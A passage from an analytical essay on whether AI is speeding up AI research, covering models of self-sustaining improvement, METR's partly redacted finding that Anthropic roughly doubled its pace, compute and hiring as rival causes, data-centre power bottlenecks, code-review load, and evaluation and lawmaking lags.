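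The interval keeps shrinking only if each advance increases research labour by more than the next advance requires. Linch thinks this may well happen, with a doubled pace this year leading to a fourfold and then an eightfold one. Linch also considers a more cautious case, in which the pace doubles once and then holds steady. But if Cotra is right that new ideas become harder to find, even maintaining the doubled pace requires the gain in labour to keep growing.

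### The condition for a self-sustaining loop

Researchers who study this question usually imagine that AI does all AI research on a fixed stock of chips. Better software then acts like a larger workforce, because the same chips can do more research. The result depends on the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles.

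Suppose the first doubling of the software takes six months, and researchers never duplicate one another's work. If r is 1.2, the next three doublings take about 5.3, 4.8 and 4.2 months, and the interval keeps shrinking. If r is 0.8, they take about 7.1, 8.5 and 10.1 months. When r is exactly 1, every doubling takes six months. A self-sustaining loop therefore requires r to stay above 1.

The GovAI paper cites central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed the research, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. The paper stresses that these estimates rest on limited data and simplified models.

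Tadepalli drops the assumption that AI already does all the research. His model has the same basic form as MacAskill and Moorhouse's, with the exponents λ for duplicated work and β for ideas becoming harder to find, but A now stands for the level of AI technology. As A rises, AI systems get more done per unit of computing power on the research tasks they can already do, which Tadepalli calls efficiency, and become able to do more of the tasks, which he calls capability.

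The loop needs both kinds of improvement. If only efficiency improved, a company would have ever more AI labour for some tasks while it waited for people to finish the others. If only capability improved, it would have to spread the same AI labour over more and more tasks. In Tadepalli's model, progress keeps accelerating only if two conditions hold:

λη/β > 1 and λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1

When A rises by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the share of research tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ%. The parameter σ measures how easily one research task can replace another. Tadepalli sets it at 0.61, so extra output on one task only partly makes up for a shortage on another.

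| Condition | Central estimate (must exceed 1) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |

Both central estimates are above 1, but the one for efficiency is only just above it. Tadepalli then ran the calculation many times, drawing each input at random from its plausible range. In 49% of the runs, both conditions held and the loop sustained itself. This never happened when efficiency progress was in the slowest fifth of its range, but it happened 85% of the time when progress was in the fastest fifth. Better data on the rate of efficiency progress would reduce the uncertainty more than better data on all the other inputs combined. But this rate is very hard to measure. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions behind existing estimates could change them by close to a factor of ten.

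The 49% figure may also be too high, because Tadepalli's model covers only the computing power that runs AI researchers. It omits shortages of compute for experiments and training runs, either of which might stop a loop that would otherwise continue. But Mowshowitz reports that METR found no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic redacted the detailed analysis, however, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Once AI can do most of the research, a self-sustaining software loop seems about as likely as not, with a lot of uncertainty in both directions.

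### Why direction alone cannot sustain the loop

AI direction affects the tasks that only people can do. They are important in Tadepalli's model because they limit how much research a company can do even with unlimited AI labour:

maximum research output = human labour × (share of tasks that only people can do)^(−1/(1 − σ))

If AI can do half the tasks and AI labour is plentiful, total output can reach at most about six times what the staff could achieve without AI. If AI direction doubled people's output on the other half, this maximum would also double, to about twelve times. The work left to people is the constraint in this case, so a gain in their output from better direction raises total output by the same proportion.

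But further automation raises the maximum much more. If AI could do three-quarters of the tasks instead of half, the maximum would rise from about 6 to about 35 times what the staff could do alone. Each generation of AI can automate more and shrink the human share further. The gain from directing people eventually stops growing, as Davidson and Hadshar also expect in physical work.

Human labour does not appear in either of Tadepalli's two conditions. In his model, a one-off rise in human productivity can therefore bring progress forward, but it cannot keep a loop going that would otherwise die out. To do that, AI direction would have to raise people's productivity by a similar percentage with every advance, which seems hard to keep up for long because people can only read, think and talk so fast.

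Tadepalli assumes that each 1% improvement in AI always has the same percentage effect on efficiency and on the remaining human tasks, but those effects may weaken over time. If they do, there may be only a short period in which a loop can accelerate, and a company with well-directed staff could get further before that period ended. AI direction would then matter most shortly before full automation, when people still did a few essential tasks and every delay in their work held up a large amount of AI labour.

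## Whether AI progress has sped up, and how much of it AI caused

If AI already multiplies research labour, the companies with the best models should be making faster progress than they used to. METR looked for this at Anthropic in autumn 2026. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. The evidence for the acceleration is fairly good, at least for Anthropic and for tasks with clear answers. The 80% estimate is much less certain, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind it. Neither figure separates the effect of AI directing people's work from the effect of AI automating it.

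### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

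The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which also covers unreleased Anthropic models. METR compared the growth in scores since October 2025 with growth between March 2024 and October 2025. The table converts each result into the time needed for an advance that used to take six months.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before | Time for a former six-month advance |
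|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR) | 3.0 months (2.0 to 4.6) |
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | 3.2 months (2.1 to 4.0) |
| Anthropic's index, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times | 2.1 to 5.5 months |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times | 4.3 months |

The choice of method affects the estimate at least as much as statistical noise does. An estimate of 1.1 would mean that the pace of progress had hardly changed. METR gives two possible explanations for why the estimate drops to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 overstates the speed-up. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, in which case including them could distort the comparison.

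The index also becomes less precise as models improve. Most available benchmarks are now too easy for Anthropic's best models. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an outside summary of the measure, few tests and models link the company's internal data to the public data. An error in that link could be mistaken for a change in the pace of progress.

Mowshowitz reports that including the newest unreleased models also raised the estimate, from about 1.7 to 1.9. With public models alone, a reader could argue that Anthropic made one large jump with its Mythos models and otherwise kept its old pace. dprkay (2026) tested a version of this idea in *dprkay's Shortform* by redrawing METR's graph in several ways. A jump at Mythos fits the scores well, but only if the trend after it is also about 1.63 times as steep as before. The jump would reduce the time left for governance once, while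 the steeper trend would mean that progress that used to take six months would take 3.7 months from then on.

The result surprised people who had modelled the question. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. This is about 80% of a doubling when causes multiply, since 2^0.8 is 1.74. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of that much acceleration by November below 4%. Mowshowitz writes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. That makes it less likely that METR's expectations biased the result, though a result this unexpected also needs more checking than usual.

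### The evidence Anthropic redacted

Outsiders can do little of that checking. Anthropic could redact any non-public information without METR's agreement, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the missing material. METR could also share its highest-level conclusions. Anthropic said it removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

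According to Bot Mutiny, the missing evidence includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Estimates of algorithmic progress would show whether Anthropic's methods were improving faster, as they should if AI was helping researchers. Without those estimates, readers can redraw the index, as dprkay did, but cannot check whether better methods caused the rise. Readers also have to trust METR's judgment about whether anything is likely to slow the acceleration soon.

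The redactions affect the 80% figure most. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted version, notes that Anthropic removed the reasons for believing that AI causes most of the current acceleration. METR itself calls the figure a guess. One Anthropic researcher told METR that they favoured an explanation that did not involve AI, but Anthropic redacted it. METR presumably considered that explanation before settling on 80%, but outsiders cannot tell whether it gave the explanation the right weight.

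METR also disclosed some limits on its independence. Midway through the work, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how the company divided compute between capabilities and safety. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. None of this suggests that the main estimate is wrong, but METR alone, working with Anthropic's permission, produced nearly all the evidence the public now relies on.

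Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI automation is plausibly the cause. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. By November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it might be about to meet the threshold, and Cotra thought it already had.

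### A late start with reasoning models

The acceleration may also have come from a change in training methods that reached Anthropic late. After METR's assessment, a comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of short posts on the forum LessWrong, compared individual companies' records on the public Epoch index. The best models' rate of improvement roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, and almost all of that acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's rate did not change in this way until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled.

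Two companies each sped up once, about a year apart, and Anthropic then caught up, so the industry as a whole has not doubled its pace twice. Nobody credited coding agents with the first speed-up, because the agents of 2024 were too weak to have caused it. nostalgebraist asks why the second speed-up should need a different explanation, when large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning could have produced both.

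The timing gives this argument some support. A model's score reflects the research that went into building it, so a rise that began in October 2025 must come partly from work done earlier in the year. Even in March 2026, Claude led only about 1% of research work at Anthropic. Agents could have helped a lot without leading any of the work, but Anthropic credited the early rise to its human researchers, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. METR agrees that other factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. Its 80% figure refers to the current acceleration, a year after the trend changed.

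A steady trend since the change would not show whether AI caused the speedup. A one-off improvement in training could produce a steeper straight line, and so could AI help that grew just fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. dprkay suspects that the pace was only about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and has recently reached twice the old rate. That pattern would fit growing AI help better than a delayed change in training, but the scores are too noisy to confirm that the pace rose this way.

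A better test is whether companies that adopted reasoning models early have now sped up again. In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 on the public index, five points above the previous record and ahead of the earlier trend. At the earlier pace of 14 points a year, the record would have risen from GPT-5's 150.0 in August 2025 to about 168 by the day of Fable's release, so Fable was about five and a half months ahead. Over those 15 months the record rose by an average of 19 points a year, nearly 1.4 times the earlier pace.

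OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied Fable about a week later. OpenAI had its reasoning speed-up in 2024, so late adoption does not explain why its newest model is also above the line. This is some evidence for a second, more general acceleration, but it comes from very few models, and errors of a few points in either direction are normal on this index.

The acceleration seen with reasoning models may be limited to certain kinds of tasks. Epoch AI found a clear speed-up after 2024 on several measures of capability, but warned that progress might not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. METR likewise limits its own result to well-specified tasks.

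### More chips for experiments

Tadepalli accepts that Anthropic has sped up but thinks AI caused less than half of the speedup. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Faster growth in experiment compute could still be a cause, and a company has good reason to expand experiment compute when AI gives its researchers more ideas to test.

The size of this effect follows from Greenblatt's formula, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45. The extra progress from one more chip is proportional to (labour ÷ compute)^0.55. If AI makes research labour four times as productive while compute stays the same, one more chip yields 4^0.55, or about 2.1, times as much progress as before. A company that can buy chips at a constant price should keep adding them until this yield returns to its old level, which happens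 when compute has also risen fourfold.

Software progress then becomes four times as fast, with labour contributing a factor of 2.1 and compute a factor of 1.9. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%, whatever the size of the AI uplift. Tadepalli applies this split to METR's 80%, attributing 44% of the whole acceleration to AI and 36% to experiment compute. The remaining 20% is still due to other causes.

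Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, collects supporting remarks by Anthropic staff. One researcher said they could "spam 10 ideas" and see what worked. Another credited AI with letting people try many more experiments at once. A third said they were now limited by ideas and compute rather than coding. More experiments need more chips, so experiment compute very probably grew.

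The assumption of a constant price is the weakest part of the calculation, as Tadepalli recognises. Anthropic has to buy scarce chips or take them from training and paying customers, and the more it takes, the more each one costs. It would therefore add less compute, and AI would get a larger share of the credit. The next table shows this effect in the same model.

| Rise in the cost of an extra chip each time experiment compute doubles | AI's share of the joint gain from AI and compute | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
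|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 44% |
| 15% | 63% | 50% |
| 50% | 72% | 57% |
| 150% | 81% | 64% |

Tadepalli writes that AI's share reaches 80% only if the cost of compute rises about 2.5-fold with every doubling (the last row). Even then, 80% is AI's share of what AI and compute achieved together. A fifth of the acceleration is still set aside for other causes, so AI's share of the whole is 64%. But the claim that AI caused less than half is also fragile, because in this model it fails once the cost of compute rises by more than about 15% per doubling, which seems quite possible when chips are scarce.

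The result also depends on how easily labour can replace compute. If researchers need both, as the staff remarks suggest, compute accounts for more of the gain. Tadepalli finds that AI's share of the joint gain then stays below 75% even if the cost quadruples with each doubling, which would be below 60% of the whole acceleration. If extra compute counts as a separate cause, AI's share looks more likely to be between 45% and 65% than 80%.

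Anthropic might have been slow to move chips to its researchers. But AI could account for 80% of the joint gain only if the company had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli finds this very hard to believe of a company that constantly reviews how it uses its chips. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts Anthropic's revenue growth at about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold for OpenAI, and notes that more revenue pays for more compute. That revenue could have expanded experiment compute even without any AI uplift, though it could also have gone mostly into chips for serving customers.

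METR does not appear to have replied publicly. It reported that it saw no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next twelve months, which is consistent with Tadepalli's argument if Anthropic can buy more compute. Tadepalli suggests that METR may have credited AI with everything the extra chips achieved, because the chips became so useful only once AI could help create enough experiments to use them. If so, the 80% and 44% figures can both be correct.

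Which figure is better depends on the question. The higher one is better for estimating what would have happened if AI had never become useful to researchers, because Anthropic would have had much less reason to buy the chips, and most of their contribution would have disappeared too. Someone asking what would happen if a government capped experiment compute, or if chips ran short, needs the lower figure, because progress would lose whatever speed the extra chips were providing. Anthropic could resolve most of the dispute by publishing how fast its experiment compute grew before and after October 2025.

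Hiring is another possible cause, and the index cannot separate its effect from the others. By dprkay's count, METR quotes 11 researchers, of whom two mention hiring and one considers it the most important factor. dprkay guesses that the number of capability researchers grows 1.5- to 2-fold each year. That growth would explain an acceleration only if it is faster than it was before October 2025. New staff also take time to become productive.

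### Google DeepMind's steady progress

In contrast to what METR found at Anthropic, Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

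This is a useful counterexample because Google DeepMind has excellent models, plenty of chips and a strong incentive to use AI in its research. If AI coding help alone could double the pace of progress, the company should have noticed some effect. A person still had to steer or contribute to 88% of code changes, which may explain part of the difference, because an agent that needs frequent attention saves far less of a researcher's time than one that works alone for a day.

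The comparison with Anthropic is only rough, because each company uses its own index and neither has published enough to show whether the two would produce the same result for the same models. Google's researchers may have had weaker agents or used them less. AI may also have helped them substantially while new ideas became harder to find, so that the pace of progress held steady instead of slowing.

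The company's account changed within weeks. In an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in Google DeepMind's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Recursive self-improvement here means AI helping to build its successors.

Both statements could be true. The October report mainly covered measured progress up to that point, while Kavukcuoglu could consider later models. AI can also be a major factor in progress without making it faster than before. Kavukcuoglu's statement is weaker evidence than the October index, because it came with no measurement and a company gains prestige from saying that its AI improves itself. But the October report does not prove that Google DeepMind's progress remained steady through the end of the year.

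### How much could come from AI direction

No published measure separates the acceleration caused by AI directing people from that caused by AI doing the work itself. METR's index scores finished models, so it can't show whether people or AI chose the experiments behind them. The 80% figure has the same limitation, because it would include both an AI system that told twenty researchers what to test and a coding agent that ran tests the researchers had chosen.

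The accounts Anthropic's staff gave METR point mainly to automation. A researcher who tries ten ideas at once still supplies or selects them, while agents write the code and run the experiments. According to Bot Mutiny, METR also found that AI could not yet produce major advances on its own in the stages of training that matter most, although researchers saw early signs that it soon might. People therefore still had important work to do, but there is no evidence that AI systems were assigning it to them.

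An AI system that directs human work would have to be very good at it to account for much of the acceleration. If software is half of all progress and nothing else changed, doubling the overall pace requires about a 7.4-fold gain in research labour. A system that made everybody 10% more productive by giving them better tasks would contribute only about a twentieth of that gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. To contribute a third, it would have to double everybody's productivity. Staff would surely have noticed an AI manager that useful, and would probably have mentioned it in the interviews.

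AI direction of human work probably accounts for a small part of the acceleration so far, perhaps a few per cent. This estimate is based on staff accounts and arithmetic, not measurement. The redactions make it somewhat uncertain, and the share could be larger if AI direction also saved chips by ending useless projects.

A company could measure the division directly by recording who chose each research task and who carried it out. A task that an AI system chose and a person carried out would count as AI direction. The company would also need to record how often staff rejected the system's choices, because if they rejected 40% of them, the system would be only an adviser.

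Because a few experiments produce most of the progress, the company should also trace each improvement in a finished model back to the person or AI system that decided to test it, rather than only count tasks. Suppose a new model contains ten equally valuable improvements. People chose nine of them, of which agents tested seven and people tested two, and an AI system assigned the tenth to a researcher. AI direction would then account for at most a tenth of the gain, and less if the researcher would soon have tried the idea anyway.

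A company could find out what people would have done without an AI planner by introducing one to each research team in turn, in random order, and comparing how many useful improvements each team produced before and after. Holding each team's experiment compute constant would avoid the problem that Tadepalli found in METR's attribution.

Surveys take less effort but are easy to get wrong. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's staff survey was little use as evidence about overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse and poorly framed, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative. A better survey would ask a large sample of researchers which of the previous day's tasks an AI system had chosen, and whether they had felt free to refuse. Anthropic already publishes the share of research work that Claude leads, and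 publishing the share that Claude assigns to people would reveal no more about the company's methods.

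## Whether AI direction speeds building, release and adoption

AI direction has probably done little so far to speed up research inside AI companies. But better direction could help people build the data centres that the research needs, prepare finished models for release and learn to use them. It would probably save the most time in code review, where skilled reviewers are already short of time, and some on construction sites. It would save very little while a project waits for a grid connection or a gas turbine. These are mostly inferences, because there are few measurements of AI direction at these stages.

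### The wait for power

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) covers 13 large AI data centres in the United States, tracked through satellite images and permits. They take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt of power, roughly what a million US homes use. The one-year figure was a company's projection for Colossus 2 in Memphis, but Epoch AI has since listed that site's computers alone as drawing 1.2 gigawatts. Most data centres are smaller, and Business Report's *The US data center boom isn’t dying* gives a median of about 18 months from clearing the land to completion.

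Arranging electricity often takes longer than putting up the building. Electrical Contractor, a trade magazine, cites the property company JLL's figure for the average wait for grid power, and CoStar, a property data company, gives waits for particular cities. Developers who want to generate their own power need turbines, which Noble, of the Electric Power Research Institute, says are scarcer than they have been for decades. Transformers are also in short supply, according to The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines*.

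| Step | Typical time in the United States | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting out a finished building | About 5 months | Epoch AI |
| Building a data centre, from clearing the land | About 18 months | Business Report |
| Getting a transformer | About 2.5 years | The Next Web |
| Getting a grid connection | About 4 years on average, 7 in Northern Virginia | Electrical Contractor, CoStar |
| Getting a large gas turbine | More than 5 years | Noble |

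A developer can build a data centre while waiting for its power connection, so the slower of the two determines when it opens. If the connection takes four years and construction takes 18 months, the builders can start two and a half years after the developer requests the connection and still finish on time. An AI system that cut construction to a year by organising the builders better would let them start six months later, but the data centre would not open any sooner.

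Organisations that the developer does not control also account for much of the wait. The four years include the utility's studies of the extra load, its plans for new transmission lines, its equipment purchases, the construction of lines and substations, and decisions by regulators. A utility could use an AI system to direct its engineers and line crews, which might shorten the studies and construction, but regulators would still need time to decide.

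There is a queue for turbines and transformers because factories lack the capacity to meet demand. GE Vernova alone had a backlog of 100 gigawatts of gas turbines in the first quarter of 2026. AI direction could help by raising output at turbine factories. Davidson and Hadshar had this kind of work in mind when they estimated a tenfold gain. Even a small part of that gain would shorten the queue, unless manufacturers also needed new machines that took years to arrive.

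Some developers avoid the longest waits for power. Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, reports that they are turning to flexible arrangements and to technologies they once thought too unwieldy. The speed of Colossus 2 suggests that a company with enough money and urgency can get power in less than four years. At such a site, construction rather than the wait for power determines the opening date, so better direction of the work could bring that date forward.

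### Directing the builders

Surveys differ on what delays construction. When the consultancy Turner & Townsend asked about data centres, 48% of respondents named power as the main obstacle to finishing on schedule. In the Associated General Contractors of America's *2026 Workforce Survey Analysis* (2026), 42% of US contractors said worker shortages had delayed their projects, compared with 29% who cited electrical equipment, 28% who cited owners halting or redesigning the work, and 26% who cited government approvals or inspections.

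The contractors' survey covers all kinds of building, but firms that had worked on data centres also named the supply of workers or subcontractors as their most common difficulty. Both surveys could be right if power mostly determines when a project can start and labour mostly determines how fast it then proceeds. About 37 gigawatts of US data centre capacity is expected to open in 2027, but by 4 August 2026 land clearing had not begun for about 20 gigawatts of it. Better direction of builders can't speed up those sites until building crews are working there.

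Even on active sites, an AI system that improves management can't create more electricians, the trade that contractors find hardest to recruit. It could reduce the hours that electricians spend waiting for materials or for another crew to finish, and it could coach less experienced workers through unfamiliar jobs. Licensing would limit the benefit of coaching, because coaching doesn't give a worker a licence. Half of the contractors said that the available candidates lacked essential skills or the right certificate or licence.

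Coaching may help more with building chip plants. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the leading AI chips, began building its first plant in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024. It blamed construction delays on a shortage of workers skilled enough to install its specialised equipment, and sent technicians from Taiwan to help. An AI system that knew the installation procedures in detail might have let local technicians do more of that work sooner.

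In the same survey, 62% of contractors named scheduling and planning among the parts of their business where they expected AI to have the greatest impact, and 49% named project management. ThinkSet, a magazine from the consultancy BRG, describes software that analyses construction schedules and identifies delays. A manager still decides what the crews do next, so this is closer to advice than to AI direction. There seems to be no good public estimate of how much time AI advice or AI direction saves in building a large data centre.

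A saving of three months on every large project would still matter. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If every new record came three months sooner, the largest site on any given date would have about 35% more computing power. Companies begin larger sites before they finish the current ones, so faster construction brings each site forward without making the next one larger. The record would therefore keep doubling every seven months, and the gain would be one-off unless AI direction kept improving.

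### More frequent releases

A company can release a finished model much faster than it can get power to a finished building. Suppose it releases four models in seven weeks, and the last only matches its rivals' best models at half the price. The lower price is a real improvement, but the best score has not risen, so advances in capability are not coming any faster. The number of releases, like the string of records that followed GPT-5, is a poor guide to how much capability the company has gained.

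Closely spaced releases may have a temporary cause, even when each new model is clearly better than the last. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5 and announced Mythos two months later. On Anthropic's own index, Mythos represented about six months of progress. Todd thought the score most likely reflected chance, Anthropic catching up with its rivals, or an unusually large increase in training compute. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times as large.

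If training compute had also risen fivefold, Anthropic would have used more than a year's normal growth in compute (MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a rate of 4.5-fold a year) on one model. That model would have arrived early, and the next one would not have had a similar jump in compute. METR's later work counts against this explanation for Anthropic's acceleration as a whole, but a one-time jump in compute could still be the reason when any company's releases suddenly bunch together.

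AI direction could make releases more frequent. Between the end of training and the launch, staff test the model, fix what they find, write documentation and prepare the software that serves it to customers. A system that sent testers to the most likely faults first, and had the documentation ready when they finished, might save several weeks. The public would get each model sooner, but this would not speed up the next advance if the company's researchers already had the model before its release.

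Frequent releases make a lot of work for outside evaluators, even when little has changed. A team that needs three weeks to test a model would need 12 weeks to test the imaginary company's four models, but would have only seven. It could reuse some of its tests, or skip the models that looked like minor updates. Skipping models is risky, because a small update can weaken a safeguard, and a cheaper model gives more people access to the same abilities.

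### Where faster coding piles up

Software companies offer good evidence of what happens when AI speeds up one stage of work and people still do the next. In the studies described here, people use AI to write code, so the results measure the effects of automation, not of AI directing people. But they also show which human work delays the rest, and therefore where better direction of people would help most.

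*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output of finished pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The typical change had also become longer, which suggests that developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

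AI use probably caused a good part of this. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and controlled for anything that affected the whole company in a given month. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold gain, though some other methods gave smaller ones. They consider this close to the most that other firms could expect, because the company was enthusiastic about AI and put no limit on spending.

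Human review did not keep up with the growth in code. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. The share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to 84%, and the share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. Because the total grew while the share reviewed by people fell, the number of pull requests with no human review rose about ninefold.

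The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month and dealt with the extra load by approving more changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise, so there was probably no sudden drop in quality. He and colleagues caution that reverts miss many defects and give little indication of whether the code will be hard to maintain. Pressure on reviewers is common elsewhere too. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of 239 developers, 77.8% said that more changes needed review since AI-written ones became common in their projects.

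In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) traced the extra code further towards the user. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: automatic code completion, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

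| Measure of output | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Some of the shrinkage may arise because the 17-fold increase in lines of code includes longer code that does the same job. But commits rose 180% and releases only 30%. Demirer and colleagues think most of the difference comes from human stages such as review and release management. Their results fit an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human work that follows, which means more code does little to make up for a lack of people to check and ship it.

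At that elasticity, a simple formula with equal weights shows how much the human stage matters:

shipped software ∝ (0.5 × code^(−3) + 0.5 × human work^(−3))^(−1/3)

If AI multiplies the amount of code by ten, shipped software rises by only 26%, and unlimited code adds almost nothing more. If an AI system also directed the reviewers and they got through 50% more work, shipped software would be 89% above its original level. These figures rest on invented equal weights for code and review, and the real process has several human stages. Still, when code is plentiful and reviewers are scarce, even a modest gain in reviewers' output from better direction raises finished software by almost the same proportion.

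Such a system could choose which changes needed a careful reading, send each to the person who knew that part of the program best, and point out what to check. It would do for code what the image classifier did for photographs. Its value would depend on how well it identified which of its own approvals might be wrong, and a mistake could let a serious flaw through. The company in the study mostly replaced human review with AI review, which is quicker to arrange than directing reviewers well.

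### From release to daily use

Demirer and colleagues also examined the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. New applications have become more common since mid-2025, but total use of new applications in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The extra applications may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. Having AI direct the developers would help with neither problem unless it led them to make something more people wanted.

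Adoption inside an organisation can also be slow because people take time to learn. In the 802-person study, developers' output rose by about 12% when they first used AI and doubled only after about nine months of use. Better models came out during those months, and He and colleagues could not separate the models' effect from that of practice. If practice accounts for much of the gain, an AI system that coached each developer on which work to delegate and how to check it might help them reach the same level sooner.

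Coaching would help less where old systems are the obstacle. Adopting AI raised developers' output by about 44% in projects the company had started since 2022, but by 12% in older ones, an effect too small to distinguish from chance. Hospitals, banks and government offices tend to rely on old software, so their gains may also come slowly. Many also need a regulator's approval, which is one reason Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to take decades.

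### Use inside the company first

A model's own developer can skip most of these delays, because its staff often start using the model before the public release. If an AI company finished a new model every six months and a hospital took five years to bring one into use, the company would finish ten models in that time. Each could help with research on the next, even if the hospital were still working with the first.

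Anthropic's Mythos illustrates the early part of this gap. Todd was still unsure when Anthropic would release it fully, but the company's researchers already knew the model well enough to judge how useful it was in their own work. Of 18 surveyed, one thought Mythos could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three more months of work on the tools around it. The survey is good evidence that internal use was well under way, but poor evidence of what Mythos could do, because Anthropic suspected that these numbers would have fallen if the researchers had discussed their answers.

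Slow public adoption therefore does not by itself slow the progress cycle, though it could eventually do so by reducing the money available for new data centres. Epoch AI estimates that a large data centre costs about $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. If customers bought little, companies would depend on investors to pay for the next site, and investors might lose patience. But by Todd's count, the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. Much of this growth may come from programmers and other early users, so revenue can grow quickly while most hospitals and schools hardly change.

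AI developers face one of the same bottlenecks as other software companies, which is human code review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* includes an analysis of code from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. Someone other than the change's author reviewed about 80% of changes with no detectable AI involvement, and the rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about eight percentage points lower. Reviewers also left fewer comments. Compared with all changes in early 2024, by June 2026 they left 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes and 46% as many on other changes.

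An AI system that directed these reviewers well could shorten the progress cycle within weeks, because the code they check includes the software companies use for research and training. A company would not need a building permit or a customer to make this change, and outsiders might see no sign of the speedup until the next model appeared.

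## How long evaluation and lawmaking take, set against the interval

An AI system that directed code reviewers well could shorten the progress cycle within weeks. A thorough outside assessment of an AI company takes about three months. New AI laws have taken between one year (in California) and more than six and a half years (for parts of the European Union's AI Act). If AI advances by a fixed amount every six months, a good assessment can finish before the next advance, but a law cannot. If the interval were shorter, the assessment might not finish in time either, and more advances would arrive before each law was in place. Rules that apply to companies rather than to particular models avoid some of this problem, but officials still have to learn in time what the companies have built.

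### Why law lags behind technology

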